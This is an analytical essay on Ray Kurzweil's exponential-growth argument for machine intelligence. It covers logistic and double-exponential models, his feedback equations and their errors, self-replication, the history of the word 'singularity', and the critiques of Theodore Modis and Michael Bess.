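# Kurzweil's exponential-growth argument for machine intelligence, and the objection that exponential growth ends

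## Exponential growth, S-curves and self-replication

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that technology grows exponentially because each stage supplies the tools for the next. He concluded that machine intelligence will pass human intelligence, go on improving itself and eventually fill the universe. Critics reply that exponential growth need not continue, and point out that viruses also multiply exponentially but have not consumed all living matter.

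### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. (A quantity that gains the same amount in each period grows linearly.) The computer scientist Ed Felten, in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, puts it another way: the increase is proportional to how much is already there. In symbols:

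dN/dt = rN

Here N is the quantity, dN/dt is the speed at which it changes, and r is the growth rate, the fraction by which N grows per unit of time. When N doubles, it grows twice as fast. Its doubling time is about 0.69/r and stays the same however large N becomes.

Exponential growth can be slow. Felten gives the examples of a bank account that earns 1% a year, which takes about 70 years to double, and an economy that grows 3% a year, which takes about 23. He finds computers remarkable for their rate of growth. In the version of Moore's law he uses, their speed and capacity grow by about 60% a year, doubling every 18 months, or 33 times in fifty years.

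To show what 33 doublings amount to, Kurzweil tells the story of the inventor of chess, who asks the emperor of China for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, twenty by about a million and thirty by about a billion. Halfway across the board, the emperor owes about 4 billion grains, the yield of one large field, and is only starting to take notice. By the last square he owes 18 million trillion. Kurzweil estimates that growing this much rice, at ten grains per square inch, would take fields covering twice the Earth's surface, including the oceans. Each square holds one grain more than all the earlier squares combined, so the first half of the board gives little idea of how large the amounts become in the second. In 2001, Kurzweil placed computing at about the middle of the board.

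In one ending of the story the emperor goes bankrupt, and in another the inventor is beheaded. The doubling determines how much rice the emperor owes, and he can owe more rice than exists.

### S-curves

The simplest way to put a limit into the formula is to multiply it by one more term:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

K is the ceiling, which biologists call the carrying capacity. The term rN is the exponential growth from before, and the bracket is the share of the ceiling that is still free. While N is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. N gains the most per year when it reaches half of K, where the bracket is one half. Growth then slows, approaching zero as N approaches K. The graph of N against time looks like a stretched letter S and is called an S-curve or logistic curve.

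Suppose a population starts at 1,000, doubles every year when it has room, and cannot exceed one million. After five years it reaches about 31,000. Unchecked doubling would give 32,000, a difference that an ordinary census error could hide. After ten years the population reaches about 506,000 instead of 1,024,000, and after fifteen it reaches 970,000 instead of nearly 33 million.

The standard example, which Kurzweil himself brings up, is rabbits in Australia, which multiply until food and space run short. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* also applies the equation to knowledge, with K as everything that could be known. If the universe holds a finite stock of useful facts, each new one is harder to find than the last, and growth levels off.

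The ceiling K can also rise. Sandberg describes a model of human population in which K rises in proportion to technology, while technology grows in proportion both to population and to itself. More people invent more things, and those inventions make it possible to feed more people. The population in this model never levels off, and it grows faster than any exponential. Much of the disagreement over Kurzweil's argument is about whether technology has a fixed K, as the rabbits do, or one that rises as technology grows.

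### Faster than exponential

If the doubling time shrinks as time passes, growth is faster than exponential. It can shrink in very different ways:

| Kind of growth | Simple example | Doubling time | Does it reach infinity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | N = e^(rt) | Constant | Not at any finite date |
| Double exponential | N = e^(e^t) | Keeps shrinking, never to zero | Not at any finite date |
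| Finite-time blow-up | N = 1/(T − t) | Halves with each doubling | Yes, at date T |

Kurzweil claims that computing grows double exponentially, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. The curve he fitted to twentieth-century calculating machines implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900 and about fourteen months in 2000. The curve still gives a finite number at any later date.

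Writers use the label "double exponential" loosely. The formula at the end of Kurzweil's derivation simplifies to an exponential of t², in which the growth rate rises by equal steps instead of equal factors, and Sandberg also calls this form double exponential. Kurzweil's formula comes from an algebra mistake that does not harm his case, because the equations he starts from give a true double exponential when solved correctly.

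A small change to the equation for exponential growth produces finite-time blow-up. If a quantity X grows according to dX/dt = gX^φ, its growth is exponential when φ is exactly 1. When φ is even slightly greater than 1, X goes to infinity at a definite date.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) describes what he calls the speed explosion. Suppose that processors double in speed for every two years of their designers' work, and that the designers are human-level artificial intelligences running on those same processors. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. Continued indefinitely, this series adds up to four years, so speed would double infinitely many times within that period. Chalmers adds that physics forbids this, though he thinks the same process might still drive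 speed up to whatever limit physics sets.

Sandberg treats the infinities in such formulas the way physicists treat those in the theory of gravity, as signs that the model has stopped applying and some omitted factor has taken over. The model may still be accurate up to that point.

Felten writes that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially over time. In a comment under his post, Paul Christiano objected that human population once did: its growth rate rose from about 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. The historical record supports Christiano. Sandberg reports that several researchers found that a blow-up curve fitted world population well, though actual numbers have fallen below it since 1970. Christiano also expected rising growth rates to reach limits eventually.

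### Copying and manufacturing

A bank balance grows in proportion to its size because the bank has agreed to pay interest on interest, while a population of living things does so because its members reproduce.

If a machine takes a month to build a copy of itself from parts lying around, and each copy does the same, there will be two machines after one month, 1,024 after ten, and more than a million after twenty. In the equation dN/dt = rN, the growth rate r is now the number of copies each machine makes per month, minus the share of machines that break down each month. A self-replicator is anything that makes copies of itself that can make further copies. A photocopier isn't one, because it copies only pages, and pages can't make copies.

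A car factory's total output, like a photocopier's, grows linearly. A plant that makes 1,000 cars a day has made 365,000 after one year and 730,000 after two, because cars do not make more cars. Car production can grow exponentially only if people keep building factories at an increasing pace, going from two plants to four to eight. Industries do grow this way for a time, but the growth depends on investors and builders, and it stops when they see no profit in another plant.

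The contrast is less sharp for an economy as a whole. Sandberg reviews input-output models, which list how much each industry must buy from every other industry to make its product. In these models, the whole economy grows exponentially if all the output is used to make more equipment, and it generally still does if households consume part of the output. No single factory replicates itself, but steelworks, machine shops, power stations and the people who run them replicate as a group, which so far cannot do so without the people.

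Software is harder to classify because it can be copied at almost no cost but needs a computer to run on. Kurzweil recalls spending years teaching one research computer to recognise continuous speech, after which anyone could download the trained patterns in seconds. Sandberg, summarising the economist Robin Hanson's work on simulated human brains, describes a population explosion of copies that would be limited by the cost and supply of hardware. This growth follows an S-curve with the stock of computers as the carrying capacity, K. The copies multiply until they occupy every available machine, and then can increase only as fast as factories make more machines.

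N also measures different things in these examples. For rabbits and viruses, it is the number of individuals, and the offspring are on the whole no more capable than their parents. For Kurzweil's computers, it is price-performance, the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, which can double while the number of computers stays the same. The same equation describes both, but the virus example applies directly only to the idea that machines will multiply and spread, and at most by analogy to the idea that they will keep getting better.

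### The word "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is roughly a point where a quantity becomes infinite, as 1/x does when x shrinks to zero. Finite-time blow-up is a singularity in that sense. Hardly anyone who writes about a technological singularity means this, and the shared word has caused a lot of trouble.

The first known use of "singularity" to describe technological change is in *John von Neumann*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann about how accelerating technology and changing ways of life gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Kurzweil prints the sentence as von Neumann's own words, but it is Ulam's summary, and Ulam does not record which of them chose the word.

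The statistician I. J. Good (1965) proposed a mechanism for rapid growth in machine intelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

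Chalmers traces the term "singularity" to an opinion article that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, published in 1983, but a talk Vinge gave ten years later brought it to a wide audience. That talk, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), uses the term for the moment when technology creates minds greater than human ones, because Vinge argued that existing ways of forecasting fail beyond that moment. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also remarked that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

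Kurzweil set out his law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and popularized the term "Singularity" in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He kept his forecast of 2045 for the Singularity in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He defines it as a period of change so fast that unaided humans cannot follow it. He states that growth rates will remain finite, with no mathematical break, and that the change is a rupture only from the viewpoint of people as they now are. The objection that nothing in nature becomes infinite therefore does not apply to his claim.

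Sandberg counts nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature, of which infinite progress has the fewest defenders, if any. Another meaning, contrary to the usual picture, is the midpoint of an S-curve, where change is fastest and begins to slow.

In a 2007 post on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the main uses of the term "singularity" into three schools: accelerating change (Kurzweil), an event horizon beyond which prediction fails (Vinge), and the intelligence explosion (Good). He argued that the mild forms of these ideas support one another but the strong forms conflict. A forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to predict what computers will do in 2099 assumes that the world will still be predictable after that arrival, which Vinge denied. The forecaster also assumes that progress will keep its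 old pace once the machines do the designing, while on Good's reasoning it should then go much faster.

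## Kurzweil's argument

Kurzweil's forecast does not depend on Moore's law, which he expected to run out by 2019. It depends on a general theory of evolution, with computing as the best-measured example. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, gave the theory its fullest statement. Put together with his essays and talks, the argument goes like this:

1. Evolution builds on its own products. Each stage yields more capable methods, which go into making the next stage, so the process speeds up.
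2. Technology continues biological evolution. People make new tools with the tools they already have.
3. Any single method of building a technology, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve and eventually stops improving.
4. As one paradigm nears its limit, researchers come under pressure to find another, and the new one takes over.
5. Computing power per dollar therefore grows exponentially through the whole series of paradigms. Success also attracts money, so the growth rate itself rises.
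6. Computers will reach the processing capacity of the human brain, and study of the brain will supply the software.
7. Machines at that level will soon pass people, because they work faster, remember accurately and can copy what one of them has learned to all the others.
8. They will then redesign themselves, and each improved version will design the next one sooner.
9. Machine intelligence will spread through the matter around it, by computing with ever smaller parts and by turning more and more matter into computers.

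Kurzweil calls the first part of his argument, which ends with the growth of computing, the law of accelerating returns. He can support this part with history and measurements, but for the rest he had to reason about machines that did not exist when he wrote.

### Evolution and technology

Kurzweil begins with the timing of biological evolution. Early steps such as primitive cells took billions of years. Once organisms had DNA, which keeps a record of designs that worked, change came faster. In the Cambrian explosion, the basic animal body plans appeared within tens of millions of years. The human line developed over millions of years and *Homo sapiens* over hundreds of thousands. Technology then became the main source of change. Sharp edges, fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, but by the year 1000 a major change took only a century or two.

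The feedback is easiest to see in the design of computers. In *The Intelligent Universe*, a talk for the website Edge, Kurzweil (2002) recalled that engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and built them with screwdrivers and wire. By 2002, designers set some high-level parameters and software worked out twelve further levels of the design.

Kurzweil estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so he expects the twenty-first century to bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. A steady doubling every decade gives only about 15,000, but he adds that the acceleration is speeding up. He admits that the rate of progress is harder to measure than computing power. Progress has no standard unit, so the 20,000-year figure is best read as an illustration.

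Kurzweil's main evidence for the wider acceleration is a graph of milestones in biology and technology, which plots how long ago each one happened against the time between milestones. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line. To show that he had not picked the events to suit himself, he pooled fifteen lists from other thinkers and reference works, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and found the same line. The physicist Theodore Modis merged the entries into 28 clusters and got the same result. Pooling evens out the quirks of individual authors but cannot remove a bias that all fifteen lists share. People probably list recent events in finer detail than remote ones, which alone would make the gaps shrink towards today.

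Kurzweil later made a more limited claim for this graph. The writer Kevin Kelly had criticised his book and cited an extension of the line to the present day. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) called the extension invalid and said that such graphs were meant only to show that change had sped up. A logarithmic scale of years before the present never reaches the present, let alone the future, so dates for future events have to come from computing rather than from the milestones.

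### One paradigm after another

Kurzweil counts five paradigms of computing, with integrated circuits, the subject of Moore's law, as the fifth:

| Paradigm | One of Kurzweil's examples |
|---|---|
| Electromechanical calculators | The machines that tabulated the 1890 US census |
| Relays | "Robinson", a British wartime code-breaking machine |
| Vacuum tubes | The computer with which CBS predicted Eisenhower's election |
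| Transistors | The machines behind the first space launches |
| Integrated circuits | The personal computer |

The change from vacuum tubes to transistors shows how Kurzweil thinks one computing paradigm replaces another. Engineers kept shrinking tubes until they could make them no smaller and still keep the vacuum. By then manufacturers were already putting transistors into radios and other small products, so a replacement was available. Kurzweil expected the same to happen again once the features of a transistor were only a few atoms wide. He thought the sixth paradigm would replace flat chips with circuits stacked in three dimensions, as in the brain, perhaps using carbon nanotubes, which are cylinders of carbon about ten atoms across.

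Whether a chain of S-curves adds up to an exponential depends on how much each paradigm improves computing and how long it lasts. If each paradigm makes computing 1,000 times better, which is about ten doublings, and lasts 20 years, the chain doubles every two years. If each lasts twice as long as the one before, growth slows even though every paradigm has a successor. If the first lasts 20 years and each later one lasts half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into 40 years, and the total improvement grows without limit in that time. The succession of paradigms therefore explains how growth can outlast any one method, but the growth rate of the whole chain has to be measured.

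The past also does not guarantee that another paradigm will follow. Five paradigms provide only four transitions, which is a small sample. In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil accepted that anyone who extends an exponential trend has to check that paradigms able to continue it are available and will not saturate. He said that this was why his book discusses candidate technologies at such length. With that condition, the law of accelerating returns is a much weaker claim than its name suggests, because the forecast also depends on an engineering judgement about particular technologies.

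### The evidence from computing

Kurzweil's best-known graph plots 49 famous calculators and computers of the twentieth century by their speed per 1,000 dollars, corrected for inflation. Steady exponential growth would appear as a straight line on the graph's logarithmic scale, but the machines follow a line that bends upwards. Kurzweil estimates from the graph that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year at the end of the century.

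He fitted a formula to these machines, where S is the number of calculations per second that 1,000 dollars buys:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The year appears in an exponent that itself sits inside an exponent, so this is a true double exponential. Some of its values are:

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Kurzweil's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001, or one every 28 hours | |
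| 1950 | About 1 | |
| 2000 | About 2.5 billion | |
| 2023 | About 10^16 | One human brain |
| 2049 | About 10^26 | Ten billion human brains |

The growth rate in the formula takes about 57 years to double, so over a decade or two the curve looks much like a plain exponential. Over longer periods the difference becomes large. If the growth rate stayed at the formula's value for 2000, 1,000 dollars in 2049 would buy less than a thirty-thousandth of the computing power given in the table.

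Famous machines tend to be advanced for their day, so the graph follows the leading edge of computing. This doesn't distort the trend as long as the chosen machines were about equally advanced for their time in every decade, but that is hard to check for the early years, when there were few machines to choose from.

Kurzweil supports the graph with trends from other fields. Magnetic storage doubled every year, although it relies on different physics from the shrinking of transistors. DNA sequencing speed also doubled every year. When the Human Genome Project began, critics calculated that it would take thousands of years at the sequencing speed of the time. It finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule, with most of the work done in the last year. These cases support his argument because they suggest that the growth has a cause more general than the properties of silicon, but they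 are all information technologies. Kurzweil grants that transportation has reached a plateau, the flat top of an S-curve. He attributes this partly to communication, which now meets many of the needs that people used to travel for, and expects nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) to make transport and energy follow the same law.

### A model of the feedback

In the appendix to the 2005 book, Kurzweil turns the feedback into equations. V is computing power per unit of cost, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t is time. The letters c₁, c₂ and so on stand for constants. He first assumes that computers improve in proportion to knowledge:

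V = c₁W

He then assumes that knowledge grows at a speed proportional to computing power, because better computers help people to design computers:

dW/dt = c₂V

Substituting the first equation into the second gives:

dW/dt = c₁c₂W

This is the standard equation for exponential growth, dN/dt = rN, with c₁c₂ as the growth rate. Its solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the initial knowledge. V grows at the same rate. So the loop between computers and the knowledge of how to build them produces growth with a constant doubling time.

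To make the doubling time shrink, Kurzweil brings in money. Let N be the spending on computing, and let it grow exponentially:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

Knowledge now grows in proportion to spending as well as to computing power:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

Dividing both sides by W shows that the growth rate of knowledge is c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which rises exponentially. Integrating over time gives:

ln W = (c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t) + constant

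W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

(W₀ here is just a constant from the integration.) The result is a double exponential, like the formula he fitted to the 49 machines.

The algebra mistake in Kurzweil's 2001 essay is in the last step, which gives V = Ca(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t). The exponents multiply, so this simplifies to V = Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²), which is not a double exponential. The gap between the two becomes large with time. For example, a growth rate might start at 20% a year and reach 40% after a decade. After fifty years, it would be 120% if it kept rising by equal steps, as in the 2001 formula, or 640% if it kept doubling each decade, as in the 2005 solution.

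More seriously, the model does not fit the history of spending even after the algebra is corrected. Its equations make the growth rate of computing proportional to spending, N, so a thousandfold rise in spending should make computing grow a thousand times faster. Kurzweil writes that the computer industry consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s and took in more than a trillion dollars a year by 2005, so a thousandfold increase since 1950 is a low estimate. Even that increase should have cut the doubling time from two years to about eighteen hours, but by his figures the doubling time fell only to one year.

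The model can still hold if money has a much weaker effect. Suppose that the growth rate depends on N to the power of 0.1, so that a thousandfold rise in spending doubles it. Growth is still double exponential, because a power of an exponential is another exponential. But halving the doubling time again would require another thousandfold increase in spending, from a trillion dollars a year to a thousand trillion, which is several times what the world economy produces today. Kurzweil could answer that machines will by then do the research much more cheaply than people, but the acceleration would then depend on his claims about machine intelligence rather than on the historical trend in spending.

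### From computers to minds

Kurzweil puts the capacity of the human brain at around 10^16 calculations per second. In 2001 he got 2 × 10^16 by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection. In his 2005 book he estimates 10^16 for a simulation that reproduces the function of every brain region, and 10^19 for one that models each neuron and connection in detail. The exact figure matters little because computing power rises so steeply on his projected curve. He calculates that if his estimate were a thousand times too low, computers would match the brain's capacity about nine years later than he predicts, and if it were a billion times too low, about 24 years later.

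In a March 2001 talk, Kurzweil granted that a computer without the right methods would be just an extremely fast calculator. He expected scientists to find these methods largely by reverse engineering the brain, which means scanning it, working out what each region does and writing programs that do the same. He often cites the researcher Lloyd Watts, whose group modelled about fifteen regions involved in hearing and compared the model's performance with that of human listeners.

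Kurzweil thinks the whole job is manageable because the genome is small. He calculates that the human genome contains about 800 million bytes and could be compressed to about 23 million, less than Microsoft Word takes up. A grown brain holds millions of times more information than that. He explains the difference by saying that the brain's wiring starts out largely random and becomes orderly as the brain learns, so researchers would need only the initial design and a way to educate the result. He probably underestimates the task, because a genome builds a brain only inside a living cell, and the 23 million bytes leave out everything the cell contributes.

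Kurzweil argues that machines that reach the human level will quickly pass it because of advantages computers already have. These advantages don't require a machine to have ideas that a person could not have had. Signals in a machine travel at close to the speed of light, about three million times faster than in the nerves of mammals. He suggests that a machine with human abilities could receive the equivalent of a twenty-year education in a few weeks, and that other machines could then download the result. Machines can also pool their memory and processing power and later separate.

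A machine that can do engineering could improve further by redesigning itself, because it will have access to its own source code, whereas people cannot rewire their own brains. Kurzweil imagines 1,000 scientists, each 1,000 times more intelligent and 1,000 times faster than a human scientist. They would use their first results to make themselves even more intelligent and faster. Once they worked a million times faster than humans, they would make as much progress in an hour as human scientists now make in a century.

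Good expected such a loop to set off an intelligence explosion. Kurzweil uses it to explain how progress will stay on the curve it already follows. Some critics had objected that change cannot keep accelerating because people would soon be too slow to follow it. Kurzweil replies that machines will be doing most of the thinking by then. He estimates that the brains of all living people together perform about 10^26 calculations per second, and that this total hardly changes. In the March 2001 talk, he expected machine computation to overtake it around 2030.

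Kurzweil pictures people and machines merging, rather than machines becoming a rival species. Microscopic robots, or nanobots, would enter the brain through its blood vessels and link its neurons to computers. He regards the resulting civilisation as human, even though almost all of its thinking would take place outside living cells.

### Growing in and growing out

In the 2002 talk, Kurzweil gives two ways this intelligence can keep growing. It can grow in, by computing with finer and finer pieces of matter, or grow out, by using more matter. Computing has so far mostly grown in, as smaller transistors fit more computation into the same chip. It has also grown out a little, as factories make more chips every year.

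Kurzweil expects inward growth to continue through molecular circuits and perhaps down to the scale of particles inside the atom. He says that scale would be a serious barrier, and growth would then turn mainly outwards. He calculates that intelligence will saturate the Earth and the solar system some time in the twenty-second century, meaning that the available matter and energy will compute about as well as physics allows. Intelligence would then spread into the rest of the universe at the speed of light, or faster if there is a way round that limit, which he labels a conjecture. Without that limit, he allows 300 years to saturate the whole universe, because capacity that grows a thousandfold per decade grows by a factor of 10^90 in that time.

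A trend in price-performance does not show how much matter will become computers, because mining ore and building power stations take more than better chip designs. Filling the solar system with computers would require the machinery itself to multiply.

Kurzweil says surprisingly little about self-replication in the talk. He mentions self-replicating nanotechnology as a milestone, but does not name it as the means by which intelligence would fill the solar system. A Nobel Prize-winning biologist had told an audience at Harvard that the technology was a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that it would take a hundred years at the current rate of progress, but concluded that it would take 25 with the rate doubling every decade.

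A date in the twenty-second century is conceivable only if production grows exponentially. If a one-kilogram machine built one copy of itself a year, and every copy did the same, the machines would weigh more than the Earth after 83 years. A factory that made a million tonnes of machinery a year, but never built another factory, would need about six million billion years to make that much. The nanobots would not have to copy themselves individually, since a whole industry could double in size if it no longer needed human workers.

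The steps of the argument therefore make quite different demands:

| Step | What has to grow | Must machinery build more of itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Computers match the brain | Computing power per dollar | No, ordinary factories are enough |
| Machines share what they learn | Copies of software | No, but each copy needs a computer to run on |
| Machines redesign themselves | The quality of designs | No for programs; new chips need factories |
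| Growth in | Computation per gram of matter | No, but it needs new ways of manufacturing |
| Growth out | The total mass of computers | Yes, for astronomical amounts of matter |

Machines could surpass human intelligence and improve themselves for decades without any robot building another robot. An objection to self-replication would therefore undermine only the part of Kurzweil's forecast in which machines fill the solar system. A robot that copied itself perfectly might also be no more intelligent than a bacterium.

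### What Kurzweil does not claim

Kurzweil considers and rejects a model in which knowledge becomes infinite. In the 2005 appendix, he points out that innovations often multiply one another's effects, so knowledge may feed back on itself more strongly than his basic model assumes. He tries the equation dW/dt = W^a with a greater than 1, which makes knowledge, W, infinite within a finite time. He then objects that infinite knowledge is "hard to imagine" when matter and energy seem to be finite, and that the trends so far match a double exponential.

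Kurzweil prefers W ln W as the extra feedback term, which he takes from the value of networks. He argues that if the Internet doubles in size, it becomes more useful to each user but not twice as useful, so a network of n users is worth roughly n log n. Adding this term to the basic model gives dW/dt = W + W ln W, and knowledge again grows double exponentially. (The solution he prints is off by a constant factor.) Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed n² instead. With feedback that strong, dW/dt = W², knowledge would become infinite at a definite date. Kurzweil's curve stays finite partly because he chose the lower estimate of a network's value.

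Some of Kurzweil's sentences can be read as claiming that intelligence is unlimited. His 2005 book describes machines augmenting their capacities "without limit", and his article *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008) describes the two resources behind exponential growth as "essentially without limit". Both claims are narrower in context. The first contrasts machines with brains, which have to fit inside a skull. The second refers to the growing order of the evolutionary process and the variety of its surroundings, the same two resources he had cited against the comparison with rabbits in Australia. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the maximum potential of matter and energy for intelligence is "a valid issue", and that it would become pressing within a couple of centuries.

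Kurzweil's own account implies an end to exponential growth. Once intelligence has saturated the matter nearby, it can grow only by reaching more matter. If it spreads at the speed of light, it fills a sphere whose volume grows as the cube of time, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. Faster-than-light travel, which Kurzweil conjectures may be possible, could avoid this slowdown.

Kurzweil also expects the Earth's living matter to survive, even if everything else goes as he predicts. In an imagined conversation in the 2005 book, a woman named Molly worries that a future civilisation will want her atoms for computing. The character Ray tells her that the whole biosphere is worth keeping and makes up less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system. Its survival would depend on what a future intelligence chose to do, and the law of accelerating returns does not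 guarantee that choice.

### His position since 2024

Kurzweil dates the Singularity to 2045 and has kept 2029 as his date for machines that match people. In the 2005 book he expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s. In that test, a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. When the American radio programme Science Friday asked him about his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he held to 2029 for the test but said it would probably happen sooner. According to TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he also gave 2029 on the podcast *Moonshots* as the date for artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with the full range of human abilities. He did not expect people to be convinced in 2026, but thought they might be in 2027 or 2028.

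Kurzweil's prediction that humans will merge with machines has also stayed much the same. According to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian news report, he expects brain-computer interfaces to take part in people's decisions during the 2030s, mainly using nanobots. PC Gamer quotes his prediction to *The Guardian* that they will expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045. In 2005 he wrote that machine intelligence would be billions of times more powerful than biological intelligence before mid-century. The newer figure is much smaller, though the two do not measure quite the same thing.

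His description of the computing trend has changed more. In 2001 he stressed that the line on the logarithmic graph bends upwards, and took this as proof of a second level of exponential growth. He later described it to Science Friday as "an absolutely straight line", with the same exponential gain every year for 81 years. That interview remark may have been loose, but expanding.mind's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, an unsigned outline of the 2024 book, also gives a single doubling time of about 16 months.

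A straight line on a logarithmic plot means ordinary exponential growth, with a constant doubling time. If computing power per dollar doubled every 16 months, it would grow about 55,000-fold between 2024 and 2045, compared with about 100 millionfold on the 2001 curve.

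## The objection that exponential trends end

Critics of Kurzweil often say that exponential trends end. They may mean any of three things:

- No exponential growth lasts for ever.
- The growth of computing will end before machines far exceed people.
- The trend so far cannot show whether it will end before that point or after it.

Kurzweil agrees that no exponential growth lasts forever. His forecast fails only if the growth ends before machines reach the intelligence he predicts, and a critic who expects that needs evidence of where the limit is. If nobody knows where the limit is, the forecast may still come true, but Kurzweil's high confidence in it is unjustified.

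### Why no exponential lasts for ever

In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, an online appendix to one of his books, the historian Michael Bess starts from Kurzweil's estimate that the twentieth century's progress would take only 20 years at the pace of 2000. Bess supposes that progress doubles again in 14 years, then in 7, then in 3.5, and so on. By the fifteenth doubling, less than three decades later, a century's worth of change would take about eight hours, which he calls absurd.

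The absurd result comes from assuming that each portion of progress takes half as long as the one before. That assumption implies infinite progress in a finite time, which Kurzweil rejects. If the rate of progress instead doubles every ten years, as he estimates, the next four portions of 20 years' progress at the starting rate take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The fifteenth ends 44 years after the start and takes about eleven months, which would still be startling but is far longer than eight hours.

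Bess's better example is the nuclear chain reaction. Each atom that splits releases neutrons that split two more, until the fuel runs out or the explosion blows the fuel apart. (He writes that the doubling works for many hundreds of cycles, but about 80 would use up a kilogram of uranium.) The example supports the claim that exponential growth always ends. But the chain reaction in a bomb releases enough energy to destroy a city before it stops, so the fact that growth ends doesn't mean its effects will be small.

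### Modis's case for an early end

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis argues in detail that exponential growth will end soon. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012), he treats the equation of the S-curve as the law of growth in competition. He applies it to rabbits in a fenced field, to epidemics and to the sales of a new product, where each buyer attracts others until few possible buyers remain. In his view, all natural growth follows S-curves, and only explosions are exponential.

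To estimate how much growth remains, Modis uses what Kurzweil calls the "knee", the place where an exponential curve seems to turn sharply upwards. Strictly, an exponential has no knee. Kevin Kelly makes the same point in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a post on his blog The Technium. He writes that the curve looks almost vertical at whatever date the graph stops, and that extending the graph by ten years makes the old steep part look flat. Modis therefore redefines the knee as the moment when growth that still looks exponential begins to have a serious effect on society, a definition he admits is subjective.

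Modis then works out how far up an S-curve growth can be while still looking exponential. When growth has reached a share p of its ceiling, the matching exponential is higher by the fraction p/(1 − p). At 13% of the ceiling the gap is 15%, which he thinks nobody could overlook. So growth that still looks exponential has reached less than 13% of its ceiling and has at least a sevenfold increase to come.

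Modis bases the other bound on an analogy with young trees, which a rabbit can eat or a larger animal can trample before they reach a tenth of their final height. He argues that, in the same way, nothing that has achieved less than 10% of its growth can matter much to society. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, a short 2011 version of his case, he concludes that any trend now near its knee can grow by a further factor of 7 to 10.

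Modis's historical cases widen the range a little. Cumulative oil production in the United States grew exponentially until about 1951. He places the knee of the curve in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses in personal transport. Production had by then reached 7% of its ceiling, which left room to grow by a factor of 14. For transistors per chip, he used Gordon Moore's expectation of three more generations. Three doublings would multiply the count by eight at most, so he placed the chips of his day at about 12.5% of their ceiling.

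The sevenfold minimum is mathematically sound. The maximum depends on the seedling rule, which Modis's own material contradicts. If chips were at 12.5% of their ceiling in 2012 and had been doubling every two years, they were at less than 0.04% in 1995. Yet Modis dates the Internet to 1995 and counts it among the 28 great milestones in the history of the universe. Computing was plainly affecting society long before it reached a tenth of the ceiling he gives it. Without the seedling rule, his argument sets a minimum for the remaining growth but no maximum.

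Even a 7- to 14-fold improvement in computing after 2012 might have been enough for machines to match the brain's raw capacity. On the curve Kurzweil fitted, 1,000 dollars bought about 4 × 10^12 calculations per second in 2012, some 2,400 times less than his estimate for a brain. A machine with the brain's capacity would cost about 340,000 dollars after a sevenfold improvement, or about 170,000 after a fourteenfold one. A laboratory could afford such a machine at either price, though no household would buy one.

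Elsewhere in the chapter, Modis allows far more growth than this. He expects computing power to end up at least 25 orders of magnitude below the 10^50 calculations per second that he attributes to Kurzweil, mainly because people will stop wanting more, as they stopped wanting faster cars. That allows up to 10^25 calculations per second, which by Kurzweil's estimate equals the computing power of a billion human brains.

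S-curve forecasts sometimes work. When AIDS was spreading exponentially in the United States, alarmists feared for the survival of the human species. Modis fitted an S-curve to AIDS deaths up to 1988. The curve levelled off in the 1990s at 2.3% of all American deaths, and the later figures followed it. He attributes this to society's ability to restrain runaway trends, and he explains road deaths the same way. They stayed near 24 per 100,000 Americans a year for decades while the number of cars kept rising. He does not identify what would restrain computing in this way.

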